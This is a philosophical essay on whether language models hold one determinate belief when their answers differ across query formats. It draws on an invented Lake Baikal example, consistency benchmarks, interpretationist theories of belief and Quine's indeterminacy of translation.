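# Does a language model have one definite belief? Interpretationist and deflationary answers

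## What it means to ask what a language model believes

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and people routinely describe them as believing things, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that a patient probably has pneumonia. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. They also disagree about whether a model, if it can have beliefs, always has one definite belief about a given matter. This second question arises because models often answer the same question differently when its form changes. Anyone who wants to report what the model believes then has to choose among the answers or explain why none of them settles it.

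### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the two stages of training that set the weights. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and code and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get a high probability. To write a passage, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

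Pretraining alone produces a base model, which can continue documents well but is bad at following instructions. Developers then train it on example conversations, and then on human rankings of alternative replies, to make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely. This post-training turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. It also gives the model habits that have little to do with any particular fact, such as when to hedge, when to decline, and how readily to agree with a user.

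Each probability depends on all of the preceding text, so two ways of asking the same thing are two different inputs. An open question has a vast number of possible answers, while a true/false item leaves two plausible ones. A bet also brings in whatever the model has learned about how people, and assistants, talk about gambling. The next-token objective rewards a good continuation in each of these settings but doesn't require the continuations to agree with one another. They mostly do agree, presumably because the training text mostly does. The program usually draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even an identical query can produce different answers on different runs. Format disagreement, meaning incompatible answers about the same proposition in different query formats, is interesting only where it exceeds this random variation.

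### An invented case: Lake Baikal

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a fictitious language model believes that Lake Baikal in Siberia holds more water than the five Great Lakes of North America combined. (Baikal does hold more, by a few percent.) The researcher puts the proposition in five query formats and repeats each query many times, always in a fresh conversation so that no answer can influence another. The model's answers to the same query hardly vary.

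| Query format | What the researcher asks for | What the model gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | A comparison of Baikal's volume with that of the Great Lakes together | Baikal holds slightly more |
| True/false | A verdict on the statement that Baikal holds more | False |
| Multiple choice | The largest volume among Baikal, the Great Lakes together, Lake Victoria and Lake Tanganyika | The Great Lakes together |
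| Stated probability | The chance that Baikal holds more | 70% |
| Bet | A decision on a bet that wins 20 points if Baikal holds more and loses 10 if it does not | Declines |

The open answer and the true/false answer contradict each other. The stated probability of 70% also conflicts with declining the bet. If p is the chance that Baikal holds more, the bet has an expected gain of 20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10 points, which is positive whenever p is above 1/3 and is 11 points at 70%. A model that put the chance at 70% and cared only about points would therefore accept, and declining looks like the choice of a model that puts it below 1/3. However, the model may be disposed to avoid bets for some other reason. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, discuss a similar case, in which a model calls an event 60% likely but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds, and find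 such conflicts much reduced in the most capable models.

We can't determine what this model believes about Lake Baikal by counting its answers. Two support one belief and three support another, but the researcher chose the formats and could reverse the majority by adding two more that produce the minority answer.

### How often real models do this

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early measurement of whether models agree with their own answers when asked to check them. It opens with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 and then marked "7+8=15" as false. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, where chance would give about 50%. Its consistency ranged from 95% on factual questions to 52% on a task about sticking to an assigned character. Those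 systems are long obsolete, but researchers still compare what models generate with how they judge it.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with more formats in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They took multiple-choice questions from six standard benchmarks and had language models rewrite each one as a true/false item, a fill-in-the-blank item and an open question, with three wordings per format. That gave 11,842 questions in four formats. Human annotators checked a sample and judged that about 98% of the rewrites kept the meaning and 92% kept the answer. A model "solves" a question in a format if it gets at least two of the three wordings right. The main measure is the number of questions solved in all four formats divided by the number solved in at least one. GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 77% of the questions in at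 least one format and 12% in all four, a ratio of about 16%. The ratio was 21% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and 29% for GLM4-32B.

These ratios make the disagreement look worse than it is, because a model that guesses on true/false items will get about half of them right and then fail the same questions in other formats. A fairer comparison starts from the fill-in-the-blank items, where guessing seldom works. GLM4-9B solved 25% of the questions in that format and 12% in all four. So of the questions it could answer without seeing any options, it missed roughly half in at least one other format. Faulty rewrites of the questions must account for some of these misses. The remaining disagreement is still large, though the models tested are open ones well behind the current frontier.

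The nearest successor to the 2023 study for stronger systems is *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026). It tested whether commercial models could produce facts that the web covers to very different degrees, and whether they could judge a correct and a corrupted version of each fact. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score for basketball games from around 2013 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when shown it, and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. If the two judgments are independent, the model would accept both the right score and a wrong one for the same game in about one case in ten. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between producing and checking, but better coverage did. The models did both well for well-documented facts, such as recent closing values of the S&P 500 share index.

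But not every gap of this kind is a disagreement. A model that declines to name a score and then recognises the right one has not contradicted itself. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out a subtler problem for studies that compare probabilities instead of finished answers. A low probability of producing an answer is poor evidence that the model thinks the answer is false. For example, when asked what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, a model should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" when checking, but it will rarely produce the second because the phrase is rarer. Questions with several right answers, such as a request for an example of a noble gas, cause the same problem.

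In tests on harder and more practical questions, recent systems still give different answers when the format changes, though how much varies widely between models. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the same six patient scenarios as multiple choice and as free response. Expert graders passed one version and failed the other in 16 of the 42 pairs. This count is a weak measure of conflicting belief because six of the sixteen came from a single case about the neck, each system was given each version only once, and graders failed correct multiple-choice answers if the reasoning was bad. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests decisions to act rather than factual answers, but it includes repeated trials. Across five equivalent formats of the same 48 questions, the largest shift in how often a model chose to act ranged from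 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Models whose choices varied more between identical repeats also shifted more between formats, which suggests that some format disagreement occurs where a model has no firm answer.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to the last two rows of the Baikal table. Models gave the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, made a decision about the same patient. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that was missing from the stated probabilities. The discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

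### Three explanations

In the Lake Baikal case, perhaps the model has **one belief, and some formats measure it badly**. It might believe that Baikal holds more, but lean towards "False" whenever a statement sounds surprising, and decline bets because post-training discouraged gambling. Or its degree of belief might be near one half, so that a slight bias in each format is enough to change the answer. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, and Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to models, which can fail a task for reasons incidental to the ability being tested. Formats do have such quirks. In *DelegationBench*, varying the order of the options brought the models' choices closer to those of human annotators. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will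 later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The 70% in the Baikal case might therefore reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer rather than an estimate of probability.

This explanation needs a reason, independent of the answers, for trusting one format over another. Without such a reason, the hypothesis that the true/false item distorts the belief is as good as the hypothesis that the open question does. Calling either answer an error then presupposes what the model believes, which is what the researcher set out to find.

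Alternatively, the model might have **several beliefs**, each of them definite, with different question formats drawing on different ones. Davidson and colleagues produced behavior that looks like this. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and later on an altered version with a new answer. When asked open-ended questions, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked to check an answer, they could accept either, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. But a model that says yes to any pairing familiar from training would behave in the same way, and that habit doesn't seem enough to count as two beliefs. The hypothesis also explains nothing if every format gets its own belief, because it then fits any set of answers. One way to limit the count is to assign the beliefs to different believers since,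 as Smolin and Wilder note, a belief might belong to the trained model, to a single run of it, or to a character it enacts.

The last possibility is that there is **no fact about which answer is the model's belief**. The model has stable dispositions to answer in five ways, those dispositions have causes in its weights, and someone who knew all of this would have nothing more to discover. Asking which answer is the real belief would be like asking at exactly which step a walker leaves the hill and enters the valley. This is a stronger claim than that the researcher cannot tell which answer is the belief, because it implies that even a better test would have nothing to detect. Some descriptions would still be wrong, such as saying that the model believes Baikal is a mountain when it answers in every format that Baikal is a lake. A defender of this explanation has to show that nothing else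 about the model, including what happens inside the network as it answers, singles out one answer as its belief.

Neither the rate of format disagreement nor success in reducing it can show which of these explanations is right, because all three allow for both. When Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on questions in all four formats, their ratio rose from 16% to 21%, while extra training on multiple choice alone slightly lowered it. On the one-belief explanation, training on all four formats made the questions better measures of the model's belief. On the several-beliefs explanation, it made separate beliefs agree more. If there was no fact about what the model believed before, the training may have created some definite beliefs.

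### The realist assumption

Much of the technical work on consistency assumes the one-belief explanation. *RankAlign* (2025), a paper on the gap between generating and checking, states the expectation that models be "consistent in reporting their beliefs even when queried differently". The word "reporting" implies that the beliefs exist before the model answers. The full realist assumption is that for any model and any proposition, there is a fact about whether, or how strongly, the model believes it. This fact stays the same however the question is formatted, and the model's answers are evidence for it but do not determine it.

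We need not assume that a speaker who gives inconsistent answers has a single belief behind them, though people usually assume this about one another. If a witness tells the police one thing and the court another, most listeners suppose that she has a single view of what she saw and that at least one of her statements misrepresents it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead treats a model's beliefs as patterns in its behaviour, which it measures by asking the model questions. On this approach, having a belief consists in answering consistently, so a model whose answers vary lacks a belief to that extent, rather than concealing one. The paper acknowledges that question-answering is a limited way to measure belief, and that consistency there may not carry over to other measures.

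Rejecting the realist assumption is a much weaker claim than saying that language models believe nothing. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical position on which attributing beliefs to a model is a category error, a projection of human psychology onto a text generator. A sceptic of this kind would not change their mind if the Baikal model gave matching answers in all five formats and in a thousand more. Someone who denies only that the model has one determinate belief about Baikal might well be persuaded by such agreement. They can also limit their denial to Baikal's volume and still accept that the model believes Baikal is a lake, whereas the sceptic denies that the model has any beliefs at all. Technical papers do not always distinguish these positions. Rodriguez and colleagues remark in passing that language models have no internally consistent belief about the answers to a problem,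 which would be true whether a model had conflicting beliefs or none.

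## Interpretationism: belief as what best explains behaviour

Ward and colleagues treat a model's beliefs as patterns in its behaviour, an idea philosophers defended long before there were language models. Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the view that a system has a belief if and only if attributing that belief is part of a good enough explanation of the system's behaviour. This is stronger than the claim, which nearly everyone accepts, that behaviour is evidence of belief. A rash is evidence of measles, but a patient can have the rash without the disease. Interpretationism rules out the same gap between behaviour and belief, because any system whose behaviour is explained well enough by a belief has that belief. The American philosophers Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis developed the best-known versions from the 1970s on.

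### How an interpreter arrives at a belief

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the example of a dog near unattended food. Someone who wants to know what the dog believes starts by recording what it does and in what circumstances, including what it can see and smell. She assumes the dog is largely rational, meaning it mostly believes what its evidence supports and mostly does what would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. Then she assigns beliefs and desires together, because she can't work out either from behaviour without assuming something about the other. A dog that ignores a sausage may not have noticed it, or may not be hungry. She uses her assignment to predict something she has not yet observed, for instance that the dog will go to the table once its owner leaves. She does the same with rival assignments and keeps the one that best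 balances predictive accuracy and simplicity.

The method needs the penalty for complexity and the assumption of rationality because, as Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs*, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences will rationalise any behaviour. The dog might be starving but convinced that the cat has poisoned the sausage. Wilder concludes that attributing beliefs is useful only against some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances, even though no real agent fully meets it.

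Decision theory gives one exact version of such a standard. An ideally rational agent has a probability P(s) for each state s the world might be in and a utility U(a, s) for taking action a in that state, and it chooses the action that maximises Σ P(s)U(a, s). Savage's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if it were maximising such a sum. Wilder proposes calling this P the agent's belief. He and his colleagues applied a test based on this proposal in the experiment by Yamin and colleagues on medical decisions. If the belief sums up everything the agent knows about the patient, the agent's decision should give us no further information about the true diagnosis once we know the belief.

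Dennett called his version of the method the intentional stance and contrasted it with two other ways of predicting a system's behaviour. We can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from what its programmers designed it to do. If we take the intentional stance, we instead treat it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will make the best move available. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), quotes Dennett's instructions, which are to work out what beliefs a system ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and finally to predict its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites his statement that any system whose behaviour we can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

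### Real patterns and charity

One worry about the stance is that the pattern might exist only in the interpreter's mind. Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) answers this worry with a test from information theory. Anyone can describe a body of data by listing it item by item. A pattern in the data is real if some description is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter than the list after the corrections are added.

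A belief can be real in Dennett's sense even if the behaviour departs from it fairly often. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, evenly split between yes and no. At one bit per answer, the full list takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that a set of beliefs takes 100 bits to write down and predicts 950 of the answers. Marking the 50 exceptions takes about 1,000 × H(0.05) ≈ 286 bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the information needed per answer to mark errors that occur at rate e. The total is 386 bits, which is shorter than the list, so the pattern is real. If the same beliefs predicted only 550 answers, marking the exceptions would take about 993 bits, and the whole description would be longer than the list. The two would be equally long at about 68% accuracy.

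The test isn't sufficient, though, because planetary orbits also compress well and planets have no beliefs. A model that answers "no" to every question also has a very compressible record, but a one-line rule describes it better than any set of beliefs does. So an attribution of beliefs has to do better than other short descriptions of the record, and not only better than the list.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asks what an interpreter must assume to begin understanding a speaker of an unknown language. She can observe which sentences the speaker holds true and when, but what he holds true depends both on what the sentences mean and on what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, on which she should assume that the speaker is mostly right by her own standards. If Kurt assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, she should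 take the sentence to mean that it is raining. She could instead take it to mean that it is snowing and suppose that Kurt is always wrong about the weather, but then she would have no way to rule out any interpretation. Davidson thought charity was not optional, because if we can't find an interpretation on which a creature's beliefs are largely consistent and true, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs.

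Lewis published a paper under the same title in 1974, with a different kind of charity. His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. She should credit Karl with the beliefs that would be reasonable given his evidence and upbringing, including reasonable mistakes, and with beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does. For a language model, the nearest thing to evidence and upbringing is the training text. Where that text repeats a popular error, Lewis's principle favours crediting the model with the error, while a crude rule of maximising true beliefs would favour the truth. (Davidson's own rule was less crude, since he made room for errors that the interpreter can explain.)

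Lewis's physical facts also include what goes on inside Karl's skull, and unlike the other two, he identified beliefs with brain states. An interpretationist can therefore consider what happens inside a neural network, while denying that belief requires some particular inner arrangement.

### From people to language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that beliefs explain behaviour well when the explanation predicts accurately, has power and is tractable. A powerful explanation makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and a tractable one makes predictions that are easy to derive. If we say that a friend bought a coffee because she wanted one, we can easily predict that she won't want another after three cups and may want one tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but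 nobody could use it to make these predictions.

Lederman and Mahowald then apply these measures to a model that has read that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. When asked about Lu, the model might answer that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation of these answers would have to include the training data and billions of weights. A much simpler explanation is that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has general beliefs about such professors, and this predicts most of the same answers. They do not expect better knowledge of the network's workings to undermine this attribution, just as neuroscience hasn't shown that people lack beliefs.

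That example is easy because it assumes the model wants to answer truthfully. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that we can usually guess an animal's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating). We have no comparable list for language models. In ordinary conversation, a model also only produces text, so we can't check its assertions against separate actions. If it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which assertion expresses the belief.

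Models that act provide better evidence. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, programs that give a language model a stored memory so that it can pursue plans in a simulated world. Some of these agents organised a Valentine's Day party, and their behaviour would be hard to explain without mentioning that goal. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find the behaviour of models in games suggestive for the same reason, but they judge the evidence inconclusive because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them best.

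The method can also give a negative result. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes experiments in which models readily stated preferences between pairs of outcomes. The researchers then gave the models tasks on which the quality of their work could vary. The models did better work when urged to try hard, and the quality also changed with role-play instructions and signs of harm. It didn't change when better work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. An interpreter who had attributed desires based on the stated preferences would have made a wrong prediction. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so a mistake about what a model wants can also lead to a mistake about what it believes.

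### Names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald have a second, less familiar argument for attributing attitudes to models. It is aimed at the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what humans have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They call this view bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. In a photocopy of the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because the name traces back to someone who used it to refer to him. New sentences can inherit their meaning too. A program that replaced the name with another from its training text might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful.

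New names are harder for the bibliotechnist to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but if the name is new, nobody in the training text used it for him, so it can't have inherited its reference from that text. In a variant of the task, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names. In this case the things named are also new, because the model has just drawn them.

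Lederman and Mahowald take from Saul Kripke the standard theory that whoever introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. If the model has no intentions, this one must come from a human, and they consider several candidates. It might come from the people who rate replies during post-training, but base models, which haven't had that training, can probably do the task too. It might come from the developers, but if one team built a network to chat and another built the same network to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first network produced meaningful names. It doesn't have to come from the user either, since a randomly generated prompt could contain the request. That leaves the reader, who can work out whom "Marion Starlight" stands for. However, a reader can also learn from marks and noises that have no linguistic meaning. If a frog evolved to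 make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could use it to forecast the weather, but the frog would not be speaking English.

We therefore have to credit the model with an intention, change the theory of names, or deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to the last option, and claim only that the problem should raise our confidence that models have attitudes. That limited claim seems right. The argument depends on the intuition that the invented name refers, and someone already convinced that a model is a kind of printing press can give up that intuition fairly easily. The argument also supports every theory on which models have intentions, not just interpretationism. And intending to use a name a certain way for a few paragraphs is very different from having a settled belief about the volume of a lake.

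### One believer per conversation

So far "the model" has stood for whatever has the beliefs. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), a detailed interpretationist treatment of chatbots, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that the believer is something narrower, an instance, which is the model as it runs on one particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise Goldstein and Lederman's approach as saying that the believer is whatever entity we can predict well by attributing to it a coherent and relatively simple set of beliefs and desires, provided that we don't divide the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman hold that no such set adequately predicts what a trained model in general does across all its conversations, but that an instance's behaviour can be predicted better this way.

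For example, suppose one user tells a model that Lu is a historian, and another user tells the same model that the same Lu is a dentist. The replies in each conversation will fit what that user said. If we tried to predict both sets of replies from the beliefs of the model in general, we would have to say it believes that Lu is only a historian and also that Lu is only a dentist. If the instance in each conversation has its own beliefs, there is no contradiction and the predictions are easy. Giving every reply its own believer would be too fine a division, because a belief that lasts for one reply can't help to predict the next.

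An earlier version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), raises a related problem. Beliefs should respond to evidence, but a model's weights no longer change once people are using it. The instance does respond, since it can take in new information from the conversation. This is another reason to attribute beliefs to the instance rather than the weights.

If Goldstein and Lederman are right, much of the research on format disagreement compares different believers. An experimenter who puts each query in a fresh conversation creates a new instance every time, and two instances that disagree are no more inconsistent than two people who do. But before the first query, the instances are identical, and each is disposed to answer an open question one way and a true/false item another. Interpretationists consider how a system would behave as well as how it does,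 so each instance already has the conflict between formats. Attributing beliefs to instances instead of models therefore removes the conflicts that come from what different users have said, but not those that come from the weights.

### Belief as an objective matter

Goldstein and Lederman call their position "objective interpretationism". Goldstein explains the name in a comment on a Substack post by pauldfr, which had described such mental states as merely "as if". He compares beliefs with tectonic plates, which exist if and only if the best geological theory uses them to explain what geologists observe. If behaviour is the data of psychology, then likewise beliefs exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour uses them. Nobody concludes that plates are merely "as if" objects. Goldstein adds that beliefs of this kind need no structured internal representations. In reply, pauldfr suggested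 that we take plates to be more than "as if" because we infer that they are units with causal powers. The comparison is weakest here, because geologists can say what a plate is made of and how it pushes its neighbour, but it is less clear how a belief could cause behaviour if having the belief just consists in a pattern in that behaviour.

"Objective" also implies that interpreters can be wrong. Lederman and Mahowald imagine an ancient animist who thinks an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. He finds this a good explanation, but it isn't one, because he has no independent way to say when the apple has the desire. What a system believes depends on which explanation is in fact best, which may be one nobody has thought of.

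Interpretationism therefore does not by itself imply indeterminacy. Suppose a model names Paris when asked for the capital of France, marks the corresponding statement as true, picks Paris from a list, gives it a probability near 1, and books a train to Paris when asked to plan a trip to the French capital. The hypothesis that the model believes Paris is the capital is simple and predicts all of this. The hypothesis that it believes the capital is Lyon and wants everyone to think it is Paris makes the same predictions, but only by adding a desire. The first hypothesis is the better explanation, so the model definitely has the belief. Realists and interpretationists would disagree here only about what makes the attribution true. Indeterminacy requires a tie between the best assignments, and whether ties occur is a separate question.

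One interpretation can still best explain a model's behaviour when the model is somewhat inconsistent. Lederman and Mahowald note that if a model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we may still do well to attribute that belief to it, because we can then predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, we could no longer use the attribution to predict anything and should drop it. A model that was just as inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs. They don't specify how much inconsistency is too much, and there probably isn't a single threshold, since they allow that how good an explanation must be can depend on the competing explanations.

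### Does the view attribute beliefs too freely?

DeVita objects that the intentional stance attributes mental states too widely. We could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust, and that of Deep Blue, the chess computer, by saying that it knows how to play. Both explanations may work, but DeVita thinks they don't describe what is really going on. Words such as "believe" and "want" come from the study of creatures with brains, and he argues that applying them to a language model suggests, without good reason, that it has the same kinds of states.

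Interpretationists can reply that their standard is harder to meet than it looks. Dennett gave the example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is and believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world. The attribution fits everything the lectern does, but we could already predict that it would stay put. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed simple scripted rules. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, its rules would explain its behaviour more accurately and more powerfully than beliefs would, because they would also predict its mistakes. The vacuum cleaner probably fails for the same reason, although a sophisticated one might be a borderline case.

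This reply does not cover a machine that Ned Block described in 1981, which stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. Nobody could build it, but if it existed it would never make ELIZA's mistakes, and no human could predict its replies by searching so large a table. The hypothesis that it has beliefs would score best overall on accuracy, power and tractability. An interpretationist has to accept that the machine has beliefs or add a requirement about how behaviour is produced, which would be a step towards representationalism, the view that belief requires an internal state with the right content and causal role. Language models are not such tables, because their weights are far too small to hold all the conversations they can sustain. The example still shows that interpretationism can attribute beliefs where many people would refuse to.

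Another reply is that a system doesn't have to be very sophisticated to have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald point out that many philosophical theories attribute beliefs and desires to rabbits, spiders and fish, and that on interpretationism belief requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likewise calls for more caution about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing beliefs and desires. If DeVita's worry is that people will read too much into the word "belief", this reply partly answers it. People will still misunderstand the word, but that gives us no reason to think the attribution is false. David Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has whenever its behaviour fits the interpretation, whether or not it really believes anything.

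DeVita proposes describing models in neutral terms. Instead of a belief, a model has a state that links a query, a base of information and an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids the misleading associations but helps little with format disagreement. A model that gives different outputs to five queries would have five such states, and the description doesn't specify how they relate to one another. Attributions of belief do connect answers to different questions, which makes them useful but also makes it possible for them to fail.

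### The Baikal model

Two of the invented model's five answers, the open one and the stated 70%, favour Baikal over the Great Lakes, and the other three count against Baikal. There are two serious candidates for what the model believes.

On the pro-Baikal assignment, the model thinks Baikal is about 70% likely to hold more and wants to answer truthfully. This predicts the open answer and the stated probability. To predict the rest of its behaviour, we have to add that the model tends to choose the more familiar-sounding option when the query supplies the options, and that it dislikes betting.

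Under the pro-Great-Lakes assignment, the model believes the chance that Baikal holds more is below 1/3, and it wants true answers and points. This predicts the true/false answer, the multiple-choice answer and the refusal to bet. But we have to add that the open answer repeats a stock sentence about Baikal from the training text, and that the model gives the figure 70% whenever it is unsure.

Each assignment needs two additions, and neither assignment is clearly simpler. The principle of charity slightly favours the pro-Baikal one, because Baikal holds more water and reference works report this. That isn't much of an advantage when the model has marked the statement as false.

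The method therefore requires new predictions, which the researcher can get by offering a second bet. Suppose the model dislikes betting as much as it would dislike losing c points, and otherwise cares only about its expected score. If it puts the chance at 70%, the original bet has an expected gain of 11 points, so the refusal fits the pro-Baikal assignment if c is at least 11. To test whether c is that large, the researcher can offer a bet with a prize of 11 points on something the model certainly believes, such as that Baikal is a lake. If the model declines, c is at least 11 and its earlier refusal is no evidence against the pro-Baikal assignment. If it accepts, c is below 11, and a model that put the chance at 70% should have taken the original bet.

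The researcher could also distinguish between the assignments by asking for the volume of each lake separately and having the model add up those of the Great Lakes. The correct totals are about 23,600 cubic kilometres for Baikal and 22,700 for the Great Lakes. If the model gets these right and relies on them in later tasks, such as writing a quiz, the pro-Baikal assignment would be much better supported. Asking for a verdict on the reversed statement, that the Great Lakes together hold more, would be less useful, because a model that believes it should answer "True", but one that just rejects surprising comparisons might do so as well.

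Goldstein and Lederman would ask these questions about each instance separately. The instance that gave the open answer may well reason from it later, and if so it believes that Baikal holds more, at least from then on. The instance that answered "False" may come to believe the opposite in the same way.

According to interpretationism, the model believes that Baikal is a lake, because all five answers fit that belief. But they don't justify attributing either belief about the volumes to it. Whether it has either of those beliefs depends on how it would behave in the tests nobody has run yet.

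## When rival interpretations fit equally well

Suppose the researcher ran every test she could think of on the Baikal model and the two assignments still fit the results equally well. An interpretationist holds that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. If two interpretations tie for best, and only one attributes a certain belief to the system, then on this view no further fact decides between them. Philosophers call this indeterminacy, and they call an interpretation admissible if it explains the behaviour as well as any other does.

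The argument is valid, so anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject a premise. A representationalist rejects the claim that the best interpretation of behaviour settles what a system believes, because the system's internal states might favour one interpretation over its rivals. Interpretationists who want to avoid indeterminacy usually argue instead that interpretations that really disagree never fit equally well.

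### Quine's translators

The argument derives from one about language by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who taught Donald Davidson. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's best-known example. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language, who says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The speaker assents to the word whenever there is a rabbit and dissents when there is only an owl, so the translator translates it as "rabbit". A second translator translates it as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so every observation that supports the first translation also supports the second.

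Asking the speaker would leave both translations open. The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she also had to translate the words for "is the same as", and her rival can translate them as "is part of the same rabbit as". The speaker's "yes" then fits both dictionaries. A researcher who asks a language model which of its answers it really believes has a similar problem, because she then has to explain the model's reply under each interpretation too.

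In the rabbit example, the two translations of "Gavagai" are true on the same occasions, so choosing between them doesn't change which sentences are true. Quine also had a broader argument about whole theories. Suppose theories A and B differ but have the same observable consequences. Two translators who both accept A could agree about when the speaker assents to each sentence about his surroundings, yet one could conclude that he believes A and the other that he believes B.

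Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between a lack of evidence and a lack of fact. Once we adopt a physical theory, we take it to fix all the facts about the world, including those about the speaker's body and behaviour. The choice between translations remains open even then, so the translators are not missing a fact that would settle it.

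Quine's argument for indeterminacy works only if he was right about which facts matter. He counted only the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour, and Robert Kirk objected that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Interpretationists about belief need a similar restriction, but their theory of what belief is gives them a reason for it. If that theory is wrong, their argument for indeterminacy fails too.

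### Scales of temperature

Davidson accepted that several interpretations can fit a speaker equally well, but thought this was almost trivial. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and that doesn't make temperature unreal. In one of his examples, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true, and if the interpreter shifts everything else in the same way, no other sentence changes from true to false.

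The comparison with temperature works when a rule converts each statement in one system into a statement in the other. For temperature, the rule is F = 1.8C + 32. Two systems related like this are notational variants. They express the same facts in different notation, so both give the same prediction about whether the pond will freeze. Likewise, if we multiply all of an agent's utilities by ten and add five, it makes the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set this kind of ambiguity aside as unproblematic because rescaling doesn't change the agent's preferences.

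But this kind of ambiguity can't make it indeterminate whether a model believes something. 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature, whereas the Baikal model has a certain belief on one of our interpretations but not on the other. Davidson would have agreed that the cases differ. As Curry (2020) explains in *Interpretivism and norms*, Davidson held that there is a correct answer to whether someone has a given attitude, just as there is to whether the temperature is below freezing. His comparison therefore supports only a harmless indeterminacy, in which the choice of interpretation makes no difference to which beliefs someone has.

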